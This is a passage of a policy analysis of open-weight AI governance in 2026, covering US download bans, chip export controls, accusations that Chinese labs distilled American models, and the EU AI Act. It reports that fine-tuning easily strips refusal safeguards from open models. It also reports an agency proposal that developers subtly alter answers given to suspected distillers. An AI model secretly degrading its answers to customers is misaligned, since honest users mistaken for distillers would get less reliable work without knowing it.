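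Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloading would be lawful. It would face the free-speech problem that Vagle raises about licensing, and the emergency powers law bars the president from regulating trade in "informational materials". Judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. Nobody has tested in court whether the exemption covers model weights.

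Just Security suggests that a company alleging theft should go to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. This probably wouldn't work for downloads either, because a federal appeals court held in 2015, in a case about digital files for making dental aligners, that the commission's power over imported "articles" covers only physical things.

If Congress passed a clear statute and the courts upheld it, enforcement would depend on who held the weights. Hugging Face and the American cloud companies have offices, customers and lawyers, so they would comply within days. Companies that run models on their own machines would mostly comply too, because an employee might report them. Tom's Hardware notes that more American companies now run models this way to keep their data in-house and cut costs, so there would be many private copies to find.

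A person with no business to lose could ignore the rule. K3's documentation links to ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba, as well as to Hugging Face, so the files would stay online even if every American site deleted them. American internet providers could block ModelScope, but anyone could get around the block with a cheap VPN. An attacker would find it harder to rent chips than to get the files. American cloud companies would have to check what their customers were running, which they mostly avoid for privacy reasons, and foreign ones would have no duty to check.

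A ban on distribution would therefore probably delay the least capable attackers, who need a ready-made service, until they found a foreign one. Moonshot itself also offers hosted access to K3, which required only an account. Organised groups would be delayed by the three and a half hours it takes to download the files, or not at all if they already had them.

Foreign governments have seen that open weights can both strengthen and weaken their sovereignty. Malaysian officials describe Chinese models as something they can control, according to Sharma, and users do keep a downloaded model whatever the American or Chinese government decides. But the next version may not be available, and a country that has trained its engineers to use one company's models will want it. An American ban would not affect foreign users of K3, except that customers of American clouds would have to switch providers,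 some presumably to Alibaba.

### What the government did

By early December 2026 no federal rule prevented a private American company or citizen from downloading, running or selling access to K3. On 24 July Uren said that the administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the administration had put none there over distillation by 15 October. One possible reason Zhou mentions is Sacks's suggestion that the government had less need to step in if closed developers could block distillation themselves.

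The Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' access to American chips in foreign data centres under a rule that took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule may slow the development of future Chinese models, but it does not affect those already published.

The restrictions already in force apply to the government's own use. A defence act of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Texas, New York and Virginia had already barred DeepSeek's app from government devices in early 2025, within weeks of the release of R1. These rules sensibly aim to keep official data off a Chinese company's servers, but they do almost nothing to limit who can obtain open weights, since a state employee could still download R1 at home.

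Congress was considering broader versions in the autumn. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models or software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The Senate's defence bill would apply a similar rule to the Pentagon and names ten companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Neither bill had become law by mid-October.

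If either passes, it will affect software suppliers most. A company that sells one product to both hospitals and federal agencies would have to keep Chinese models out of the product or maintain two versions. Many would choose the first, so a rule about government purchasing could also reduce private use. One of Axios's sources expected such pressure to be "slower and more durable" than a ban.

### Whether the threat changed anything

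Moonshot published K3's weights on the date it had promised, within a week of Bessent's warning, and released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. The threat of sanctions evidently did not delay either release by much, if at all.

American companies also kept offering the model. Nvidia's page *Kimi-K3* (2026), last updated on 27 August, described it as "ready for commercial or non-commercial use". Nvidia needs licences to sell chips to China, so it had more to lose than most companies from angering the Commerce Department. Its willingness to host K3 five weeks after the threat is fairly good evidence that the industry did not expect a ban.

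There is less evidence about customers. Sharma writes that Moonshot's revenue from paid access had reportedly tripled by early September. That figure is worldwide and includes a popular launch, so it could have tripled even if some cautious American banks stayed away. Zhou expects federal contractors and regulated companies to reduce their use of Chinese models, but gives no example of one that has. A survey of contractors' software before and after July would show this more clearly than revenue figures.

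American developers published more open models that autumn. Reflection AI, a startup in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first, Beam, in early October, and Amazon followed with Ergo in December. The administration wanted American alternatives to Chinese models, and both companies may have hoped to sell to customers who were nervous about K3. But Reflection had set out to build open models well before July, and Nvidia gains from any open model that runs on its chips. The threat of a ban may have made Beam and Ergo easier to sell, but it is unlikely to be why the companies built them.

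## Chip controls and action against distillation

Moonshot could ignore the threats over K3 because it had already trained the model. The US government has more influence earlier, while a developer still needs chips to train on and, often, a stronger model to learn from. American companies design the best chips and sell access to the best models, so the government can try to withhold both.

With fewer chips, a developer has to train smaller models or spend longer training each one. It can also run fewer of the experiments researchers use to decide what to build next. Chip controls therefore slow the development of open and closed models alike, which delays any release. Action against distillation removes a shortcut, so the developer has to do more of the work itself.

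### The chip rules in late 2026

BIS has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It grades chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to sell advanced computing chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The seller must show that the sale will not delay American customers'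 orders, and it may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to US customers. An American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for Chinese companies' sites outside China.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. This figure is from House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million. But the records list the approvals as "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia has said it stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licences. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged its own developers from buying the H200, to steer them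 towards Chinese chips. American controls were therefore only part of the reason Chinese developers were short of chips in 2026.

The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers chips that never enter China. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that rents out significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is American.

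"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over linked sites, and a data centre that switches to Chinese customers after buying its chips is also covered. Operators that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

Developers often train with 16-bit numbers, which halves an H200's speed to about 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 760 H200s using 40% of their capacity for useful work would do about 10²⁵ operations in a year, three times what DeepSeek needed for R1's base model. A model with as many active weights as K3, trained on a hypothetical 30 trillion tokens, would take about 1.9×10²⁵ operations, or about two years on the same cluster. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough computing power abroad to train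 a respectable model, but would have trouble keeping up with the frontier by doing so.

The November rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's entry for closed weights, 4E091.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Prosecutions cover only a small part of the smuggling. One case made public in December 2025 involved $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. At a typical price of about $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Each installed chip draws roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so this would be 750,000 to a million chips, about as many as BIS approved for sale. This is one firm's estimate, but even a quarter of that number would far exceed the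 number in the prosecutions. House Democrats are now asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Renting chips was simpler than smuggling them because it was widely thought to be legal, although BIS now disputes this for some past arrangements. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. This suggests the rule is having an effect, though some delayed contracts may go ahead under licences. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more in China and use foreign data centres to serve customers.

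### Two years behind, or six months?

The best-known estimate of how far the shortage has set China back comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that he told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's compute and was two years behind as a result. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports his estimate of the lag as six to 18 months. Both figures come from leaked accounts of a private meeting, which Liang has not confirmed. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes the remarks as "widely attributed" to him and reports that DeepSeek suspended a second fundraising round days after they spread.

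According to the minutes quoted in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Liang, the founder, thought the largest American models used about 800 billion weights per token, compared with tens of billions for the best Chinese ones. He said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model that large even if it spent all its new funding on compute. American developers rarely disclose the sizes of their closed models, so his figure is presumably a guess. K3, announced two months later, came close to the best closed models in general ability, though it uses only about an eighth as many weights per token as Liang attributed to the largest American models.

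Liang was speaking to investors whose money would help pay for chips, so he had reason to stress the shortage. But he also described a problem that chips would not solve. He says in The Low Down's partial translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, that the gap lies mainly in high-quality, human-labelled training data, where the bottleneck is time. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it, and he expected Chinese developers to mostly solve the problem within a year.

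Chinese AI companies also have less money to spend. Cheung and Wang cite 2025 figures showing that America's four biggest technology companies spent $350 billion or more on AI, while comparable Chinese companies spent less than $40 billion. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the compute shortage at Chinese startups to limited capital as well as export controls. Lifting the controls would therefore not close the gap in compute.

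The clearest reported delay is to DeepSeek's successor to R1, which was planned for May. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had postponed it after repeatedly failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use those chips, so American controls were again only part of the cause. Liang has not given up on Chinese chips, and told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering chips for training as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. He estimated that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. Other dated delays are hard to find, because a developer that needs longer can announce its model later.

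### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap

A country with a twentieth of another's compute can be less than two years behind it in model capabilities. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives one reason, which is that companies train the models and each has only part of its country's chips. It estimates that OpenAI has 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%, a five- to tenfold gap. Another reason is that training methods improve, so a developer that reaches a given level later needs less compute to get there, partly because it can use what others have published in the meantime.

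For illustration, suppose every developer's compute grows fourfold a year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. Together, these have the same effect as a 12-fold yearly increase in compute with unchanged methods. A developer with 1/k of the leader's compute is then log k / log 4 years behind in compute but only log k / log 12 years behind in ability. The last column of the table assumes that the developer also halves the compute it needs by distilling the leader's model.

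| Compute gap | Lag in compute | Lag in ability | Lag in ability with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 26 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 20 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 5-fold | 14 months | 8 months | 4 months |

Both of Liang's reported estimates fit the first row if the two-year estimate referred to compute and the six-to-18-month estimate referred to models. The last row is close to AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in open models' cyber capability. However, the growth rates are assumptions, and the lags would be longer if closed developers kept their best methods secret.

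In this example, halving a developer's compute adds 3.3 months to its lag in ability, whatever the initial gap. Ending distillation has the same effect if distillation had halved the developer's need for compute. A control that slows the growth of the developer's compute adds more to the lag over time. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the lag would grow by 3.3 months every year.

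The November rule is too recent to have shown any such effect. Chinese companies keep the chips they already have at home, and data centres abroad can continue serving their existing Chinese customers until mid-February 2027. A delay would therefore show up mostly in models due later that year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

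Chip controls and action against distillation could delay the world's best open-weight model by less than they delay Chinese models, because developers elsewhere also publish open weights. Amazon's Ergo trailed the closed frontier by only about three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did, so holding back Chinese developers for longer than that would not have delayed the best open-weight model any further unless American developers also held back.

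### What distillation can copy

To distil a model through a paid service, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the long trial and error behind those answers. Developers commonly distil their own models. DeepSeek did this to make the six smaller models it published alongside R1, and American companies do it too. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's closed model in breach of its terms of use.

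A developer can't catch up by distillation alone, because it needs a capable model of its own to train and can't begin until the stronger model is available. In the July statement Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that distillation could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

GLM-5.3 is some evidence of what a developer can do without copying another model. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, so Z.ai had no ordinary way to send it questions, yet GLM-5.3 had similar hacking abilities five months later. Fable 5 was on general sale from July, but its safeguards blocked many hacking requests. Z.ai may still have used it, or other American models, to improve GLM's general programming ability, which also helps with hacking.

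### The accusations against six companies

The fullest official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, often through resellers that hid who was asking. They say that the Chinese government probably knew, that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, and that it significantly shortened their development times. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

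Some details in the agencies' account don't fit together. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not for the R1 it published in January 2025. The models the agencies say Moonshot used include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

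The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Kratsios and Bessent had already made this accusation, which Moonshot denies. Fable 5 had been on public sale for a total of only 18 days when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have collected many of its answers in that time and used them in the last stage of training. But it must have started training a model with 2.8 trillion weights well before then, so Fable 5 can't account for most of what K3 can do.

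Anthropic had published more specific figures in February 2026. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed some 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert objected that DeepSeek's share was too small to have made much difference to its models. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's exchanges would total only 1.5 billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of what it used to train R1's base model. MiniMax's would total 130 billion, which is still small compared with the trillions of tokens used in a model's first stage of training, but could matter a great deal in the later stages, where developers use much less data.

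Distillation may explain less of the gap's narrowing than the agencies suggest. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit the developers' efficiency. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the copied data, and no developer has published such a comparison. The timing of K3 and the example of GLM-5.3 suggest that distillation shortens the lag but is not the main cause of Chinese progress.

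### Remedies for distillation

The agencies advise American developers to look for accounts with unusual patterns of use, share what they find with one another and with cloud providers, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Some developers had already made copying harder. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to customers in China, and OpenAI shows users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text.

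These measures also affect honest customers. Seeing only a summary of a model's reasoning makes it harder for them to check how it reached its answer. Altered answers are worse, because if a developer mistook a customer for a distiller, that customer would get less reliable work without knowing it. The agencies do not propose limiting open weights.

The NCSC found that attackers buy access from resellers, so shutting resellers down would also hinder some of those attackers. It would do less to stop smaller developers from catching up, since they can distill K3 or GLM-5.3 instead of Claude.

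No slowdown was visible by early December. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, about eight weeks after the advisory, and by Raschka's measure the model trailed the closed frontier by only 64 days. Moonshot had probably collected much of its training data before the advisory came out, so models released in 2027 will be a better test.

### Does a shortage of chips encourage publication?

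Chip controls might delay Chinese models but also make their developers more likely to publish them. A company with few chips can't serve many customers itself. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own chips, and the developer still gains users, reputation and outside improvements. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services already help Chinese models spread this way. Cheung and Wang describe open weights as China's response to its lack of compute, and add that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model once they have its weights.

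Differences among Chinese companies fit this explanation. ByteDance, which has its own cloud business and many more chips than a startup, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba, another large cloud company, publishes most of its Qwen models but sold Qwen 3 Max only as a service. According to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite, Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything, while its managers cared more about revenue from paid access. But both companies can also sell closed models through their large existing businesses, so chips may not be the reason.

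Z.ai's history suggests other motives. The company kept its flagship model closed in 2024, two years after the chip controls began, and changed its mind after DeepSeek published R1. Li Zixuan, its head of product, said R1 had shown how famous a company could become by publishing a model while still earning money from paid access. He also said that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service, so Z.ai had to offer open models to enter the American market. Both reasons would remain if Z.ai had more chips. Liang, too, told investors that publishing models and making money from them were compatible, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

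A shortage of chips is therefore probably one motive among several, but the November rule may strengthen it. Moonshot will need licensed data centres if it wants to rent large numbers of American chips abroad to serve a closed model. If it publishes the weights, a company in Singapore that already has such chips can run the model for its own customers, apparently without falling under the rule. However, K3's licence requires large hosts to have an agreement with Moonshot, so BIS might argue that they are providing compute "for" a Chinese company. If the rule encourages publication, ByteDance and Alibaba should start publishing models they would previously have kept closed.

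### Chips as leverage over foreign developers

Supporters of chip controls argue that the United States has no better way to influence models trained outside its jurisdiction. Amodei calls the controls the most efficient and direct way to stop an authoritarian government from overtaking American developers. He adds that they indirectly reduce the danger of misuse by hampering the training of models "that are out of reach of US law". His company competes with the developers the controls hold back, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. A chip shortage affects Moonshot even if China doesn't agree to the controls, whereas China would have to adopt a testing requirement or publication ban for it to bind the company. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that manufacturers cannot currently make enough AI chips to meet demand, which gives the United States more leverage.

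Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and that the controls may have caused this by pushing China to build cheaper models and its own chips. But the gap might have closed faster without the controls, and Liang himself reportedly regards compute as China's biggest disadvantage, so the narrowing alone doesn't show that the controls failed. Their argument about self-sufficiency is stronger. When the US government offered the H200, the Chinese government told its developers to buy Chinese chips instead, which it could hardly have done without a domestic industry to protect.

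Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises the assumption that chips will remain a chokepoint, citing smuggling, more efficient methods and frequent changes in American policy. It recommends also limiting training compute and cloud access, jointly with allies, because unilateral rules leave gaps between countries. The November rule covers some cloud access but still depends on foreign governments. BIS can't inspect every data centre in Malaysia, so it has threatened import restrictions and tighter limits on chip supply for countries that tolerate evasion.

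## The EU AI Act and licences that exclude Europe

Chip controls have some effect because Chinese developers need something American companies make. The European Union makes few of the chips and few of the leading models, but it has about 450 million consumers. Foreign companies often follow EU rules everywhere when a separate version for Europe would cost too much, a pattern that the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in 2012. But the developer of an open-weight model can exclude Europe at little cost by adding one sentence to the licence, as Meta and Tencent both did in 2024.

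### What developers must do

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Part of it regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that a model must have used at least 10²³ operations in training to count as one, which is typical for a model with a billion weights. A developer that makes such a model available in the EU as part of its business becomes its "provider", wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges. Uploading the weights to a site where Europeans can download them is enough, and the duties fall on the developer, not the site. On this reading, Moonshot came under the Act when it put K3 on Hugging Face.

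Providers of open models have fewer duties, on the theory that publishing the weights and architecture already makes a model transparent. But publication reveals little about the training data, so these providers must still meet the two duties concerning data.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
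| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | No | No | Yes |

A model qualifies as open only if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it, as the MIT licence on GLM-5.2 does. A licence fails if it forbids commercial use or makes large users seek separate permission. K3's special terms for large hosts would therefore probably disqualify it. Meta's Llama licences fail because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for permission.

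Even a fully open licence earns a model no exemption under the Act if the model carries "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives biological and chemical incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control as examples of such risk. The Act presumes it in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American Diffusion Rule, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. DeepSeek's R1 fell well below it. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, DeepSeek's rise led policymakers to consider changing the threshold. K3 is very likely above it, because a model with as many active weights would cross it after about 16 trillion tokens of training, little more than DeepSeek used in 2024.

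Distillation can keep a model under the compute threshold, because the Commission counts the operations used to generate private training data but not those used to train the model that generated it. Under the Diffusion Rule, the operations used to train the generating model could count as well.

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model carries no systemic risk because it doesn't match the most advanced ones. It can't argue that safeguards make the model safe. Since the guidelines compare a model with the most advanced models available at the time, an open model that trails them by several months might avoid being classed as a systemic risk, even if it is more dangerous than anything the drafters had in mind in 2024. K3 came too close to the best closed models for Moonshot to easily argue that it lagged behind.

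These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market then, including R1, have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's power to investigate and fine began on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that a 2026 amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it prefers to start with technical discussions.

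### The Code of Practice and models nobody can monitor

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter on how developers of systemic-risk models can comply with the EU AI Act. Under the code, a developer decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, tests the model, and releases it only if every systemic risk is within that limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the limit themselves.

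Much of the chapter concerns what happens after release, when the developer of an open-weight model can no longer see who is using it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the Code therefore encourages these developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

The Code also expects safeguards to withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, in light of how the developer releases the model. This is hard to achieve with open weights because users can easily undo refusal training. A developer may have to show that the model would be acceptably safe with its safeguards removed, or else keep dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI took the first approach before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged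 that they stayed below its own limit. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where Özcan and her co-authors work, notes that OpenAI had postponed the release over safety concerns, under its own framework and without outside oversight. The postponement came before the Act's duties began, so little of the credit for it belongs to the Act.

The Code's sixth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a developer to protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes them. The requirement does not apply if the model is weaker than one that anyone can already download. Each strong open release therefore relaxes the rules for weaker closed models, as it does under the Diffusion Rule's floating threshold.

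The rules for people who modify models leave a larger gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally become providers only if they use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who removes a model's safeguards and reposts it would usually have no duties as its provider, and the original developer can't stop them.

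The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused the whole Code, having complained that it set Europe "down the wrong path", and no Chinese developer signed, according to TechInformed. Refusing is legal, since developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories can still release open weights. Mistral has built much of its reputation on them, and Amazon had signed before it published Ergo.

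### Meta's and Tencent's exclusions

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The terms of Llama 3.2, released that September, gave people living in the EU and companies with their main office there no rights to its two vision models. They could still use the text-only versions. Every model in the Llama 4 release of April 2025 could process images, so the same clause covered all of them.

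Tencent's restrictions went further. Its licence for Hunyuan-Large, a text model released in November 2024, covered the whole world except the EU. Later Hunyuan licences also exclude Britain and South Korea, and they forbid people in the excluded places from using even the models' outputs.

If the duties for systemic-risk models had caused these exclusions, the models closed to Europeans should have been the largest ones. The table uses Meta's own training compute figure for Llama 3.1 and the 6 × N × D formula for the others.

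| Model | Training operations | Licensed to EU users? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8×10²⁵ | Yes |
| Hunyuan-Large (November 2024) | about 2×10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | about 3×10²⁴ | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) | about 4×10²⁴ | No |

The only model here above the threshold was available to Europeans. In 2024 Meta said its concern was data protection law, after regulators had asked it to pause plans to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. That does not fully explain the exclusion, because Meta licensed the vision models in Britain, whose data protection law is nearly the same. Tencent's licences give no reason. South Korea passed an AI law in December 2024, but Britain had none, so Tencent may have wanted to avoid several kinds of legal risk. The AI Act probably contributed to some of these exclusions, but there is little evidence for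 this.

European users of closed services have also had to wait. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its American launch, following questions from the Irish data protection regulator. Anthropic opened its Claude chat service to the EU in May 2024, ten months after the United States and Britain. OpenAI's video generator Sora arrived in early 2025 after a delay of nearly twelve weeks. All three delays came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. They also kept Europeans out more effectively than a licence clause, because a hosted service can block most visitors from a given country.

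### The files are still there

Hugging Face blocked European users from Meta's own download pages for the Llama 3.2 vision models. But other people had uploaded copies, and the popular program Ollama would download one without checking where the user lived. Tencent put Hunyuan-Large on Hugging Face without any such barrier. Licence terms are no better at stopping determined users outside Europe. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Llama for military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbids.

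The clause therefore matters mainly to people who care about complying with it. A German software company that builds a product on Hunyuan-Large would risk a copyright claim from Tencent, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. Under the Act, the original developer normally remains responsible for a model inside another company's product. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat the company that brings the product to the European market as the model's provider. The German company would then have to summarise training data it has never seen, which few legal departments would approve.

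Meta may not have succeeded in shifting its responsibility. Under the guidelines, an exclusion counts only if it also covers products meant for the European market, but Meta's terms expressly let Europeans use products that contain its vision models. An American company could therefore sell Europeans a Llama 4 assistant without breaching the licence, and the Commission might still regard Meta as the provider.

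Most Chinese developers did not exclude anyone. EuroProspects describes a review from before enforcement began, which found that 88% of the Chinese models it covered were accessible in the EU, although only 12% disclosed basic information about their training data. European companies have been adopting Chinese models. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-design software and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. It attributes the trend partly to the shutdown of Fable 5 in June.

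### Enforcement against Chinese developers

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The Commission didn't name the recipients. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

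Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had written to developers that hadn't published their training-data summaries or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Some Chinese developers were probably among them. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request, and then a fine.

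The Commission has been watching DeepSeek in particular. An internal document seen by MLex lists concerns about government surveillance, military uses and misuse by criminals, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies including DeepSeek. But by early December the Commission had announced no action under the Act against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes follow-up questions about recent safety incidents, but these went to OpenAI and Anthropic.

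European regulators had moved faster against DeepSeek's own service. In January 2025, ten days after R1 came out, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The weights stayed online, and anyone in Italy could run them without sending DeepSeek any data. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) concludes that such measures protected Europeans from a service with documented faults but may have deepened their dependence on American companies.

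An order to withdraw K3 would have the same problem, because it could not reach existing copies. Leila Chaibi, a French member of the European Parliament, doubted that EU rules could deal with the open models likely to appear within six to twelve months, including Chinese ones. According to Agence Europe, a Commission official replied that the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act together would give AI systems a high level of cybersecurity. Those laws may make European products harder to break into, but they don't stop an attacker from using a downloaded model.

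### Effects outside Europe

No developer is known to have kept weights private everywhere because of the AI Act. Meta and Tencent published theirs and restricted only who could lawfully use them, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three months after enforcement began. A developer could, however, have decided against publishing without outsiders knowing. The Act may also have led signatories such as Amazon to test their models more thoroughly, which would benefit users everywhere because they all download the same files. Showing this would require comparing the signatories' testing before and after August 2025.

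The Commission has the most influence over companies that earn money in Europe, and a developer that gives its weights away has little to lose there. Such a developer could exclude Europeans from its licence and still sell hosted access to everyone else. A large fine for Moonshot or DeepSeek might therefore lead to more exclusions rather than fewer releases. Huxiu suggests that Chinese developers also have a reason to avoid closer cooperation with Brussels, since it could bring them into conflict with China's own limits on sending frontier weights abroad.

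## China's own controls on its open-weight developers

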